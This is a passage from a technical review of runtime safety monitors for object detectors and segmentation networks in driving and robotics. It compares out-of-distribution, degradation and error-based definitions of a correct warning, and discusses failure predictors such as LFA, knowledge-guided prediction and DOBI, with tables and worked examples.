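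The manifold doesn't require boxes, and it is trained to be less sensitive to content, so it should be able to distinguish frame A from frame C. But images without objects were not tested separately.

Finally, the test design that put output signals at a disadvantage favours the manifold, which gets full credit for flagging a slight blur even when the detector still finds every pedestrian. Becker and colleagues state that their score measures deviation from nominal imaging conditions and doesn't predict errors. They note that a detector may work well on some degraded images and fail on clean ones because of unusual objects or context. Their training doesn't address semantic shifts, and the monitor scores each frame without using earlier ones.

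## Whether a changed image means a failing detector

An AUROC depends on which images the evaluators decide should set off an alarm. Becker and colleagues counted every degraded image as one that should, and Keser and colleagues counted every image from outside the training distribution. Other researchers count only the images on which the monitored network makes an error. The same monitor can do well under one definition and badly under another.

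### Rival definitions of a correct warning

Developers' evidence that a detector works comes from images like its training data. They can't vouch for its output on other images, which is the case for warning about any unfamiliar one. Keser and colleagues add that a monitor fitted to the training data doesn't require developers to guess what will go wrong. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, a 2024 analysis of such monitors, gives the example of a system deployed at night, whose performance could be expected to fall even if all the categories it encounters are familiar.

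Becker and colleagues want a warning only when the image is degraded, whatever the scene, so a sharp picture of an unfamiliar street should not trigger one. They think many detector failures come from a gradual loss of visual detail, which can happen in any scene.

A third definition ties the warning to errors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs it gets right:

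D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

where Ω(x) is the correct answer. A perfect monitor accepts every input in D_f and rejects all others. Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor exists to stop wrong output from reaching the rest of the system, and that distance from the training data is only a proxy for this. The proxy is also vague. A network that classified 94% of a set of small photographs correctly still managed 80% after the experimenters brightened them, and it isn't obvious whether the brightened photographs count as OOD.

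Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object to rejecting changed images for a different reason. They want a monitor to accept known objects in a changed style and reject only new kinds of object, because machine learning aims to produce models that work beyond their training conditions. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark that includes this setting, gives the example of a blurry image of a dog, which a classifier should still recognise as a dog. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, a monitor for a system trained on chest X-rays from a single image bank has to accept chest X-rays from other hospitals and reject X-rays of hands.

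Their score subtracts style from the overall density:

SEM(x) = log p(x) − log p(xₙ)

p(x) is the density of features from the network's top layers, which mix content and style. p(xₙ) is the density of simple statistics from the first layer, which mostly describe style. If content and style vary independently, subtracting log p(xₙ) from log p(x) leaves only content. Suppose that a clear picture of a pedestrian has log densities of −10 and −4, and that fog lowers both by 6, to −16 and −10. SEM is −6 with or without the fog, so a monitor for degradation would need the p(xₙ) term that SEM removes.

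In practice, it is hard to keep style from affecting a score. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tested seven OOD methods with thresholds set to reject 75% of images with new classes. All seven also rejected correctly classified images, and significantly more of them when the style had changed.

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose that the monitor accept every image the deployed classifier gets right and reject every image it gets wrong, including ordinary ones. Under this rule, accepting all covariate-shifted images is correct only if the classifier gets all of them right, and rejecting them all is correct only if it gets all of them wrong. The table shows the percentage of images that two classifiers, trained in different ways, got right on shifted test sets.

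| Test images | Ordinary ResNet-50 | CLIP ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Newly collected photographs | 72.4 | 59.5 |
| Sketches | 24.1 | 35.5 |
| Other artistic styles | 36.2 | 60.6 |
| Photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong | 0.0 | 22.8 |

Only one of the eight values would justify a blanket policy. The choice of definition can also reverse a verdict on a monitor. Averly and Chao tried to reject all images in other artistic styles when the classifier's confidence was low, using a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images. The monitor accepted 72% of the images in other styles with the ordinary network and 92% with CLIP. If every shifted image should trigger an alarm, the monitor looks much worse with CLIP. But CLIP also classifies many more of these images correctly, and under the model-specific definition the monitor should accept those.

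Object detectors can also fail badly on known objects in a changed style. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) reports that mAP fell by about 76% for Faster R-CNN and 69% for a version of RT-DETR when COCO objects appeared as tattoos. A monitor that accepted all these images because their classes were known would have let most of the resulting errors through.

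### The four combinations

A driving system can receive a changed or an unchanged image, and its detector can be right or wrong on either. The last four columns give the correct response under each definition.

| Image | Detector | Example | Warn if unlike training data | Warn if degraded | Warn if a new kind of object | Warn if the detector errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Right | Clear road, pedestrian found | accept | accept | accept | accept |
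| Changed | Right | Light haze, pedestrian found | warn | warn | accept | accept |
| Unchanged | Wrong | Clear road, pedestrian half hidden by a parked car and missed | accept | accept | accept | warn |
| Changed | Wrong | Dense fog, pedestrian missed | warn | warn | accept | warn |

In the light haze, the car slows down or hands over control although its detector is working. This reduces what safety engineers call availability, the readiness of a system to do its job. The half-hidden pedestrian is a safety problem. Such pedestrians are common in training data and the image is sharp, so even a perfect monitor of image quality or familiarity would raise no alarm when the detector misses one. Ferreira and colleagues list such in-distribution errors among the threats a safety monitor should handle, and note that the best COCO detector at the time had an mAP of only about 63.

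No row produces a warning under the full-spectrum definition, because a pedestrian is never a new kind of object. The definition is useful to a developer who wants to know which classes are missing from the training data, but it does not help with the pedestrian in the fog unless the detector improves.

"Right" and "wrong" are also less clear for a detector than for a classifier, which returns a single label. RT-DETR found 16 of the 18 people in the clean aerial frame from *AegisBench*. If any missed person counts as an error, a monitor should reject that frame too, and it would reject nearly every crowded scene. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a looser version of the model scope, which contains the inputs on which the model is "acceptably accurate". Someone then has to decide what is acceptable, and missing a pedestrian ten metres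 ahead should presumably count for more than missing one on a distant pavement.

Misses probably deserve more weight than false detections in low-quality images. *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (2026) counted correct, missed and false detections in each image for a YOLO pedestrian detector. At a confidence threshold of 0.7, precision stayed high in low-quality images, so the detections it reported were usually correct. Linking the detector to an image-quality monitor raised recall on most low-quality images but somewhat lowered overall precision.

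Wang and colleagues note that some earlier measures of image quality for machines compare the output with the correct labels to check accuracy, while others compare it with the output for the undamaged image to check consistency. Checking consistency isolates the harm done by haze, but a car needs an accurate detector. A detector that misses the half-hidden pedestrian both in clear air and in haze gives consistent output that is wrong.

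### The case against OOD labels

Guérin and colleagues tested how much safety a flawless OOD monitor would provide. They paired each of three sets of small images with nine kinds of OOD data and used two network architectures, for 54 combinations. The OOD data covered new classes, covariate shifts and adversarial attacks, which are changes designed to fool a network. To simulate the flawless monitor, they rejected every image labelled as OOD and counted the classification errors that remained.

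With new classes, the monitor caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors, even though the network misclassifies every image of a new class by definition. The missed errors were on ordinary images. The monitor caught a smaller share with covariate shifts and attacks, and it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

The network's reported accuracy on the original photographs was 93.7%. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of original and brightened photographs, and a monitor rejects exactly the brightened ones.

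| Brightness factor | Accuracy on brightened images | Share of all errors caught | Share of alarms on correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 76% | 80% |
| 3 | 55.2% | 88% | 55% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 91% | 38% |

The monitor detects brightening with an AUROC of 1 in every row, but at a factor of 2, four out of five alarms are unnecessary. The share of errors it catches also depends on how common the change is. If only one photograph in ten is brightened by a factor of 2, the monitor catches 26% of the errors, because most errors then occur on unchanged images.

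Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the results depended on whether they used OOD labels or error labels. Outside-the-Box was clearly the most cautious monitor when judged by the errors it caught, but not when judged by OOD detection. An engineer who chose a monitor by its OOD results could therefore pick the wrong one. For monitors fitted to training data, Guérin and colleagues suggest leaving out the training images that the network misclassifies. This raised the average share of errors caught by a version of Outside-the-Box from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in precision.

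These experiments tested image classifiers on small pictures, so the percentages don't apply to driving. The logic still applies, because even a perfect fog alarm will miss any errors a detector makes in clear weather.

Errors can be hard to find even when monitors are judged on finding them. *TrustLoRA* (2025) shows, with a small image classifier, that covariate shift makes correct and incorrect outputs much harder to separate. Averly and Chao are more optimistic, finding that the more accurate a classifier is on shifted images, the better a monitor can identify its correct outputs among them. But they used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and rises automatically when more outputs are correct. A monitor that accepted everything would score 0.53 if 36% of outputs were correct and 0.75 if 61% were, so part of the trend may come from the measure.

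Averly and Chao's other main result favours detector-dependent signals. On shifted images, the classifier's plain confidence usually separated right from wrong outputs better than more elaborate scores did. This is compatible with the weak results for confidence in Becker and colleagues' tests, because the monitors there had to flag every degraded image.

### Two detectors and one score

A score computed without the detector is the same for every detector, so a single threshold cannot give the right warnings for two detectors that fail on different images. Suppose that detector A misses pedestrians in both light haze and dense fog, while detector B misses them only in dense fog. A separate encoder gives the hazy image a score of 0.3 and the foggy one 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor is right for B but misses A's failure in haze. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 catches that failure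 but causes a false alarm for B.

Here the two detectors differ only in how much fog they tolerate, so separate thresholds of 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B solve the problem.

They don't help if the detectors fail on different images, for example if detector A fails with motion blur and detector B fails when the sun is low.

| Image | Score | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 0.6 | misses the pedestrian | finds the pedestrian |
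| Low sun | 0.4 | finds the pedestrian | misses the pedestrian |

A threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer on both images for detector A and the wrong answer on both for detector B. No other threshold works for B, because it would have to be below 0.4 to flag the low sun and at least 0.6 to accept the blur. Swapping the two scores would make 0.5 work for B, but then no threshold would work for A. Whenever two detectors rank a pair of images in opposite ways, a score that orders the pair correctly for one orders it wrongly for the other.

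The limit applies strictly to scores from pixel statistics and separate encoders. A score computed from a detector's backbone changes with the detector, so it could in principle reflect that detector's weaknesses. But nothing ensures this if engineers fit the score to clean or degraded images rather than to the detector's errors.

How much this matters depends on how often detectors disagree about which images are hard. In *SULAND v2* (2026), a benchmark for finding landmines on the ground with cameras, every detector lost accuracy when conditions changed, but most of the YOLO and RT-DETR models lost far more than the Faster R-CNN variants. These average losses can't show whether the detectors also ranked individual images differently.

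Averly and Chao's accuracies show that opposite rankings occur among classifiers. The ordinary ResNet-50 is 12.9 points more accurate than CLIP on new photographs, so it is right and CLIP is wrong on at least 12.9% of them. CLIP is 11.4 points more accurate on sketches, so it is right and the ResNet-50 is wrong on at least 11.4% of those. If any photograph from the first group is paired with any sketch from the second, no shared score can order the two correctly for both networks.

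Wang and colleagues' result points the other way, since the scores from their two groups of detectors had a rank correlation of about 0.95. However, averaging over a group hides the peculiarities of its members. A standard formula, due to Spearman and Brown, relates the correlation R between two averages of k measurements each to the correlation r between single measurements:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

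If each group contained ten detectors and all pairs of detectors were equally similar, an R of 0.95 would correspond to an r of about 0.66. On this rough estimate, detectors share much, but far from all, of their ranking of degraded images, and a detector-independent score can capture the shared part.

### Filtering Indian road images

Keser and colleagues tested whether a density score finds images on which a network performs badly. They took three semantic segmentation networks trained on images of German streets and ran them on the Indian Driving Dataset. They also fitted a normalizing flow to Grounding DINO embeddings of the German images and used it to rank the Indian images by density. They then kept the highest-density 75%, 50% or 25%.

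The measure of performance was mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area where the prediction and the correct labelling overlap, divided by the total area that either covers, calculated for each class and then averaged. For the network with a ResNet-50 backbone, mIoU rose from 43.6 on all images to 44.7, then 46.9, and then 49.4 on the best-fitting quarter. It also rose at every step for the other two networks, so the fit score captured some difficulty that all three share.

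The gain of 5.8 points requires rejecting three quarters of the images, so a car that used segmentation only on the accepted quarter would have to do without it for the rest. We can also estimate the mIoU of each quarter from the published figures if we treat mIoU as an average over images. This is only approximately true, because mIoU pools pixels by class.

| Indian images | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
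|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting quarter | 49.4 | 50.5 | 38.4 |
| Second quarter | 44.3 | 46.2 | 34.8 |
| Third quarter | 40.5 | 43.7 | 33.0 |
| Worst-fitting quarter | 40.1 | 43.0 | 30.7 |

The two ResNets perform about equally well on the third and the worst quarter. The score identifies images that resemble German streets, on which the networks do better, but it hardly separates poor fits from very poor ones, which is a weakness in a monitor that should warn about the worst cases.

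The experiment also doesn't compare the density score with the segmentation network's own confidence. The density score is clearly better than chance, because keeping a random quarter of the images should leave mIoU about the same. But if keeping the quarter with the highest confidence raised mIoU to, say, 52, the separate encoder would add little on these images. A later section explains risk-coverage curves, which show this comparison for every share of accepted images.

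Finally, the thresholds came from ranking the Indian images themselves. A threshold set on German images rejects nearly all the Indian ones, so an operator in India who wanted to keep a quarter of them would first have to collect local images.

### Correlation between conditions and within them

In recent studies, larger shifts usually go with worse performance. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) added three levels of fog to German street scenes. Its density-based monitor was better at detecting foggy images when the fog level did more harm to segmentation. *Semantic Library Adaptation* (2025) describes a system that chooses among sets of extra weights, each trained for one visual domain. Segmentation was generally better when an image was closer, in CLIP's embedding space, to the domain of the weights in use.

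Both results compare conditions or domains, but a monitor in a car has to identify individual unsafe frames. A score that only detects fog can still correlate with errors. Suppose a detector fails on 5 of 100 clear frames and 50 of 100 foggy ones, and a monitor scores every foggy frame higher than every clear one but orders frames at random within each group. Its AUROC for predicting errors is 0.78, even though its scores don't separate the foggy frames where the detector fails from those where it works.

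*Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) criticises image-quality scores on similar grounds, arguing that shifts which look alike can affect detectors differently. It proposes estimating how a particular detector responds at different confidence thresholds under current conditions. A warning would then be specific to that detector and would not require judging each image.

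### When nobody has labelled the failures

Defenders of the other definitions can reply that failure labels often don't exist. A developer can collect and label foggy images, then record the detector's errors on them, but can't do this for an unforeseen lens crack or sensor fault. Becker and colleagues therefore assume that no examples of failure are available during training.

Guérin and colleagues partly answer this. The monitors in their experiments also learned only from training images, but their proposal is about how to judge a monitor, and errors are easy to compute on any labelled test set. An engineer can therefore fit a monitor to clean images and still measure how many errors it catches. This doesn't help with unforeseen conditions, which have no test set either. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) adds that Averly and Chao's framework exposes the problems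 of existing methods but doesn't solve them.

A warning that an image departs from nominal conditions is still useful if engineers interpret it correctly. It means that the tests which showed the detector to be reliable did not cover images like this one, even if the detector happens to find every pedestrian. Treating every such image as unsafe is a precaution, and it causes the needless alarms in light haze.

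*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes judging an input by the network's internal picture of the scene, rather than by how familiar the image is or whether the output is wrong. According to the paper, guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA calls this picture the "situation representation" and distinguishes monitoring it from monitoring the input or the output. The proposed monitor rejects an image if the representation lacks the features on which the network's final stage has been shown to rely. It could catch an image that looks normal but produces a confident, unsupported output. The idea suits a landing system, because a runway should be in view. It would be harder to apply to pedestrians, because their features are missing both when the road is clear and empty and when fog hides someone.

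Ferreira and colleagues, who include Guérin, agree that a monitor should be judged by how well it catches the detector's errors, but they still use the categories of shift to plan tests. A monitor may catch most errors caused by sensor noise and few caused by snow, so they want engineers to test it against every threat identified in the safety analysis.

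## Monitors trained on the detector's own errors

To catch a detector's errors, developers can train a failure predictor on records of those errors. Roboticists call this approach introspection, because the perception system assesses its own reliability. A failure predictor learns the weaknesses of one detector, which avoids the problem of using one score for two detectors with different weaknesses. However, it needs recorded failures and may not recognise failures unlike those it was trained on.

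### Early failure predictors

Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Perception*, built a failure predictor for a small drone that flew through a forest. The drone's software estimated depth from the video of a forward-facing camera and classified each of 78 short flight paths as free of trees or not. A separate network took the raw frames and the motion between them as input, and predicted how many paths the software would classify correctly. Training it required no human annotation, because a stereo camera on the training flights measured depth more accurately, and the researchers counted a path as misclassified if the two cameras gave different results for it.

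When the predicted risk of failure was too high, the drone moved sideways for a few seconds to get a better view. With this system, it flew an average of about 1,000 metres without crashing. The predictor also identified unreliable images better than the depth software's own uncertainty estimates, which performed close to chance for the least accurate of the three depth methods tested.

Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, moved from raw images to the detector's internal features. They noticed that when a detector misses a traffic sign, its features often still respond strongly at the sign's position. Their monitor finds regions with a strong response but no reported box, and classifies each region as a missed sign or a harmless pattern. They trained it on Belgian images and set the threshold so that it found 80% of the missed signs. Its alarms were then correct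 90% of the time in normal weather, 89% in simulated rain and 77% in simulated fog.

The true loss in fog is probably larger. Fog raised the share of signs that the detector missed from 25% to about 60%, and when misses are more common, more of the monitor's alarms are correct even if it is no better at recognising misses. A sign that leaves no response in the features also gives the monitor no region to classify, and such signs don't seem to count towards the 80%. If the fog in frame C removes all trace of the pedestrian, this monitor can't flag the pedestrian either.

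### What counts as an error

Recent failure predictors usually label whole frames. A frame gets the label y = 1 if the detector misses at least one annotated object, and y = 0 otherwise. *TRIM* (2026) applies this rule to 3D detection with point clouds, and its monitor takes features from several successive frames as input. One variant predicts the label of a later frame, to warn before the failure happens.

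If a frame counts as an error whenever the detector misses at least one object, crowded frames are more likely to count as errors. A detector that finds each object with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, makes an error on 10% of frames with one object and on 65% of frames with ten. On a test with equal numbers of both, a monitor that uses only the number of objects predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.79. Good results on street scenes may therefore come partly from recognising busy streets.

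Fog causes the opposite problem. An empty road in dense fog is labeled "no error", because there was nothing to miss. Frame C looks the same but is labeled "error". If 5% of such frames in the training data hide a pedestrian, the best possible predictor gives each of them an error probability of 5%, far below the 65% for a busy street in clear weather. A threshold low enough to flag frame C would also flag nearly every busy street. The 5% is the correct probability of error, but it doesn't show that the detector would miss a pedestrian if one were there.

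### Layer Feature Attention

Earlier failure predictors for 2D detectors mostly used the last layer of the backbone. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, use four stages of it instead. Their method, Layer Feature Attention, has four steps:

1. Average the features of each stage over all positions in the image. With a ResNet-50 backbone, this gives lists of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 numbers.
2. Convert the four lists to the same length with learned weights.
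3. Combine them with a small attention network, which learns how much each stage matters.
4. Compute the probability of an error from the result with a small classifier.

The failure predictor's labels come from images that the detector has not trained on. Keser and Knoll fine-tune the detector on one part of a driving dataset and freeze it. They then record its errors on another part, train the predictor on those records and test it on the rest. A detector makes fewer errors on its own training images, so a predictor that learned from those images would underestimate the risk. On KITTI, which has 7,481 labelled images, this split leaves about 1,500 for training the predictor.

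The table compares LFA with two other monitors trained on the same labels. One uses only the detector's confidence scores, and the other uses only the last layer. "Missed" is the share of error frames that set off no alarm.

| Dataset and detector | Confidence: AUROC | Missed | Last layer: AUROC | Missed | LFA: AUROC | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.854 | 18% | 0.891 | 6% | 0.912 | 21% |
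| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.735 | 31% | 0.793 | 20% | 0.842 | 20% |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.798 | 42% | 0.774 | 33% | 0.805 | 13% |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.701 | 17% | 0.697 | 4% | 0.716 | 3% |

LFA has the highest AUROC in every row, but on BDD100K, the larger and more varied dataset, its lead over the confidence scores is less than two points. Confidence did badly at recognising degraded images but does much better here, where the task is to find errors and the monitor has learned from examples how confidence relates to them.

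The 3% miss rate in the last row comes with many false alarms. Combined with the published F1 score of 0.805, it implies that 31% of the alarms were false. If the scores of frames with and without errors follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.716 and this miss rate imply that the monitor raises an alarm on roughly 85% of error-free frames.

In the first row, LFA misses far more error frames than the last-layer method does. The reported figures suggest that error frames were common, although Keser and Knoll attribute LFA's misses to the accuracy of the fine-tuned DETR, which they believe left few error frames. The last-layer method has an F1 score of 0.95 and catches 94% of error frames. If F1 refers to error frames, about 96% of its alarms must be correct, which at an AUROC of 0.89 requires errors in at least 60% or so of the frames. On such data, even a monitor that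 nearly always raises an alarm gets a high F1 score, so AUROC is the safer comparison.

Using several layers accounts for about half of LFA's improvement over the last layer. On KITTI with Faster R-CNN, averaging the four stages raises the AUROC from 0.793 to 0.820, and learned attention adds the remaining two points. The attention network gives almost no weight to the earliest stage. It relies most on the second stage on KITTI and on the third on BDD100K. The degradation manifold, by contrast, benefited from early layers, especially for mild degradation. The features that reveal slight blur therefore seem to lie at a different depth of the network from those that reveal a missed car.

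All the test frames came from the same datasets as the training frames, so the results don't show how LFA would perform in a new kind of weather.

### Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, combine the detector's features with those of a vision foundation model. They consider only people, so an image is unsafe if the detector misses at least one person, whatever else it misses. The monitor works as follows:

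1. Run the detector, YOLOv8l, and take its features at three scales. Run the encoder DINO on the same image to get an embedding of 768 numbers.
2. Merge the three scales and pass them through attention layers, which can also draw on the DINO embedding.
3. Convert the merged detector features and the DINO embedding into lists of 64 numbers each, e_det and e_dino.
4. Compute the cosine of the angle between them, cos(e_det, e_dino). A small angle means "safe" and a large one means "unsafe".

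Training leaves YOLOv8l and DINO unchanged and adjusts only the layers in between, so that the two lists point in similar directions for safe images and in different directions for unsafe ones. Before this training, the angle between the lists does not indicate whether an image is safe.

Zimmermann and colleagues chose an angle so that random input would set off an alarm by default. Two random directions in 64 dimensions are nearly at right angles. Their cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√64 = 0.125, so it almost never reaches the monitor's threshold of 0.843. But an unfamiliar photograph passes through the same trained layers as any other image, so the directions it produces aren't random, and only an experiment can show what they are.

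For the main test, they set the threshold so that the monitor rejected 5% of safe images, then measured the share of people that YOLOv8l found in the images the monitor accepted. The first numerical column shows results for ordinary COCO photographs, and the other two show results for COCO-O, a collection of unusual images of COCO objects. "All six" averages results across COCO-O's weather images, cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects and tattoos.

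| Monitor | Learned from | COCO | Weather | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accept everything) | – | 64.3% | 66.1% | 29.1% |
| Nearest neighbours in detector features | safe images | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.8% |
| Classifier on DINO alone | error labels | 69.1% | 65.2% | 30.0% |
| Full method | error labels | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% |

On ordinary photographs, the method reduces the share of missed people in accepted images from 35.7% to 15.5%. The monitors fitted only to safe images barely help on these photographs. Three of them predict unsafe images with AUROCs between 0.525 and 0.543, compared with 0.929 for the full method. This is direct evidence, from an object detector, for the previous section's argument that monitoring for unfamiliar images can't find errors on familiar ones.

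Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that it is not quite fair to compare a monitor trained on errors with monitors that never saw any. Their ablations are more informative. Replacing the angle with an ordinary classifier that uses both sets of features gives 83.7% on COCO and the same 34.2% on COCO-O, so the angle itself adds little. The choice of foundation model also matters little, whereas density monitors depended heavily on their encoder. DINO, DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP all give between 84.4% and 85.1% on COCO. DINO alone performs poorly, but the published results include no classifier trained on YOLOv8l's features alone, so it is unclear how much the foundation model contributes.

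On unusual images, the monitor loses most of its advantage. Its average lead over nearest neighbours on COCO-O is 1.4 points, and nearest neighbours do better on sketches and handmade objects, although the abstract claims "large margins" over the other monitors. The conclusion reports a recall of about 85% on both familiar and novel images, which contradicts the 34.2% in the results. In bad weather, the monitor reduces missed people in accepted images by 16%, compared with 57% on ordinary photographs.

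Part of this loss probably comes from the threshold. The monitor's AUROC on COCO-O is still 0.803, compared with 0.689 for nearest neighbours, so it ranks unusual images reasonably well. But the threshold was set on ordinary photographs and lets through too many bad images from COCO-O. Recalibrating it would require labelled images from the new conditions.

Another weakness, which Keser and Knoll avoided, is that the monitor learned YOLOv8l's errors from the same COCO images the detector had trained on. The monitor may therefore have seen fewer misses, or different ones, than the detector makes on new images. The test set contains only images with people in them, so it doesn't test how the monitor handles empty roads.

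### Performance estimates for a whole dataset

Label-free performance estimation predicts a model's accuracy on a new, unlabelled set of images. *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020) introduced the task for classifiers, and later work extended it to detectors. The usual method, as in Yoo and colleagues' PCR, fits a regression on altered versions of labelled datasets. *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments* (2024) bases its regression on how stable the boxes are when some of the detector's features are switched off. For vehicle detection, it creates 500 altered sets from ten image sources, fits the regression on the sets from nine sources, and estimates mAP on the tenth.

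An estimate for a dataset doesn't identify the images on which the detector fails. A fleet operator who knew that the detector had found exactly 90% of pedestrians the day before still wouldn't know which frames contained the missing 10%. As with PCR, such an estimate can also be accurate when the underlying scores are too unreliable for single images, because it averages over many of them. *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (2020) treats estimating overall error and finding individual errors as separate tasks for classifiers. It trains a second model to disagree with the first as much as possible. The overall rate of disagreement estimates the error on the new data, and disagreement on one image is a warning about that image. *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (2020)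 is about single frames of detector output, but a frame with one pedestrian offers little to average.

### Detector Operating Behavior Inference

*Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* describes DOBI, a method that combines the two approaches. It uses a single image to predict how the detector generally performs on images in the same condition. Becker, Weiss and Hübner, who also worked on the degradation manifold, developed it for person detection with the small detector YOLOv10-Nano.

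They first ran the detector on labelled images under 18 conditions: clean images and 17 kinds of degradation, each at severities 3 to 5. For each condition, they varied the confidence threshold t from 0 to 1 and plotted curves of recall, false detections and precision. They then trained a small network to predict these curves from YOLOv10-Nano's features for a single image. The network is not given the name of the condition, and all images from the same condition have the same target curves.

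A single image may not reveal its condition with certainty. The best prediction is then a weighted average,

B̂(x, t) = Σ_w p(w | x) · B_w(t)

where B_w(t) is the curve for condition w and p(w | x) is the probability that image x comes from it. Suppose that recall at some threshold is 0.7 in fog and 0.4 in heavy noise. For an image that comes from fog with a probability of 0.8 and from noise with 0.2, the prediction is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64.

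This target avoids the problem with frame C. Recall concerns only people who are present, so a foggy road should get a low predicted recall whether or not someone is standing on it. An alarm could sound whenever predicted recall falls below a limit, but the experiments used the predictions to choose confidence thresholds and did not test such an alarm.

The prediction error is the average gap between the predicted and the true curve. For precision–recall curves, it was 0.128 when every image was assigned the average curve across all conditions, and 0.054 with DOBI. Averaging the predictions for 32 images from the same condition lowered it only to 0.044, and using all the images barely improved it further, so most of the remaining error is systematic.

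The monitor needed the detector's features. With them, its average error over three kinds of curve was 0.044. When Becker, Weiss and Hübner gave it statistics of the detector's confidence scores instead, the error was 0.109, hardly better than the 0.121 for the average curve. Confidence scores were nearly as useful as features for finding error frames on BDD100K, but they contain little information about the condition, because a low score can come from a small, distant person in clear weather as easily as from a nearby person in a noisy image.

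### Why better predictions improve detection only slightly

DOBI's predictions can help to adapt the detector to its conditions. For each image, the system chooses the confidence threshold with the highest predicted F1 score,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table compares this with simpler rules on 85,800 degraded and clean test images. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the 18 conditions, while the other columns pool all the images. The oracle uses the test labels to find the best threshold for each condition, so no real system could use it.

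| Choice of threshold | Macro F1 | Recall | Precision | False detections per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, set on clean images | 0.6407 | 0.512 | 0.888 | 0.148 |
| Fixed, set for average conditions | 0.6536 | 0.556 | 0.817 | 0.285 |
| DOBI, set for each image | 0.6604 | 0.566 | 0.799 | 0.327 |
| Oracle | 0.6620 | 0.565 | 0.800 | 0.324 |

DOBI achieves 93% of the oracle's improvement, but the oracle improves macro F1 by only 0.021. Changing the threshold can't restore detail that noise or blur has destroyed. With Gaussian noise, the F1 score is 0.441 for the fixed threshold, 0.484 for DOBI and 0.486 for the oracle, all far below the 0.862 for clean images.

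DOBI lowers the threshold in every condition, which finds more people but also produces more false detections. Recall rises by 5 points and precision falls by 9, so F1 improves only slightly. A driver might not consider this an improvement, since the number of falsely detected people per image more than doubles. A single lower threshold for all conditions achieves nearly two thirds of the F1 gain without a monitor.

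Fog is one of four conditions in which DOBI does slightly worse than the fixed threshold. The simulated fog did little harm to the detector, which had an F1 score of 0.810 at the fixed threshold, and the best threshold was almost the same as on clean images. DOBI still lowered the threshold, and the extra false detections outweighed the extra people found.

The same predictions can serve other goals, such as finding as many people as possible with at most 0.1 false detections per image. Using the predicted curves without adjustment led to exceeding this limit in 10 of the 18 conditions on average. Adding a safety margin based on validation data eliminated the violations and gave a recall of 0.462, compared with 0.438 for a cautious fixed threshold. An alarm based on predicted recall would presumably need similar calibration.

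### Combinations and conditions absent from training

With only 18 conditions, a monitor could recognise the condition and look up its curve. Becker, Weiss and Hübner tested this with a classifier that estimates the probability of each condition and averages the stored curves, weighted by those probabilities. On the 18 known conditions, the lookup predicted the curves with an average error of 0.026, compared with 0.044 for DOBI, and its thresholds were as good as DOBI's.

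A car, however, may face motion blur and sensor noise at the same time. In a further test, the researchers trained both methods on 307 conditions, including single degradations of varying strength and some pairs, and tested them on 710 new ones. DOBI predicted its curves at 32 thresholds in this test, because with the earlier 16 it would have lost to the lookup.

| New conditions | DOBI error | Lookup error | Share of conditions in which DOBI is better |
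|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs never combined in training | 0.081 | 0.087 | 49% |
| Known pairs at new strengths | 0.077 | 0.078 | 41% |
| Single degradations at new strengths | 0.045 | 0.038 | 2% |

DOBI has a lower average error than the lookup on new pairs because it makes fewer large mistakes, though it is more accurate on only about half of them. Its advantage grows with the distance from the nearest training condition, but the relationship is weak. The lookup is better when the new condition lies between two stored ones. Both are far better than the average curve, which has an error of about 0.20 on the new pairs.

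The new pairs consisted of degradations that the monitor had seen separately. Leaving out one kind of degradation altogether is a harder test. The table shows the error for precision–recall curves.

| Degradation | DOBI, included in training | DOBI, left out | Average curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.062 | 0.085 | 0.229 |
| Fog | 0.054 | 0.098 | 0.181 |
| Glass blur | 0.051 | 0.161 | 0.099 |

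DOBI still handles Gaussian noise when it is left out of the training data, probably because three other kinds of noise remain. When glass blur, which looks like a view through frosted glass, is left out, DOBI does worse than the average curve, even though three other kinds of blur remain. Visual similarity therefore doesn't guarantee that the prediction transfers, and a developer couldn't know in advance whether an unforeseen fault would behave like Gaussian noise or glass blur.

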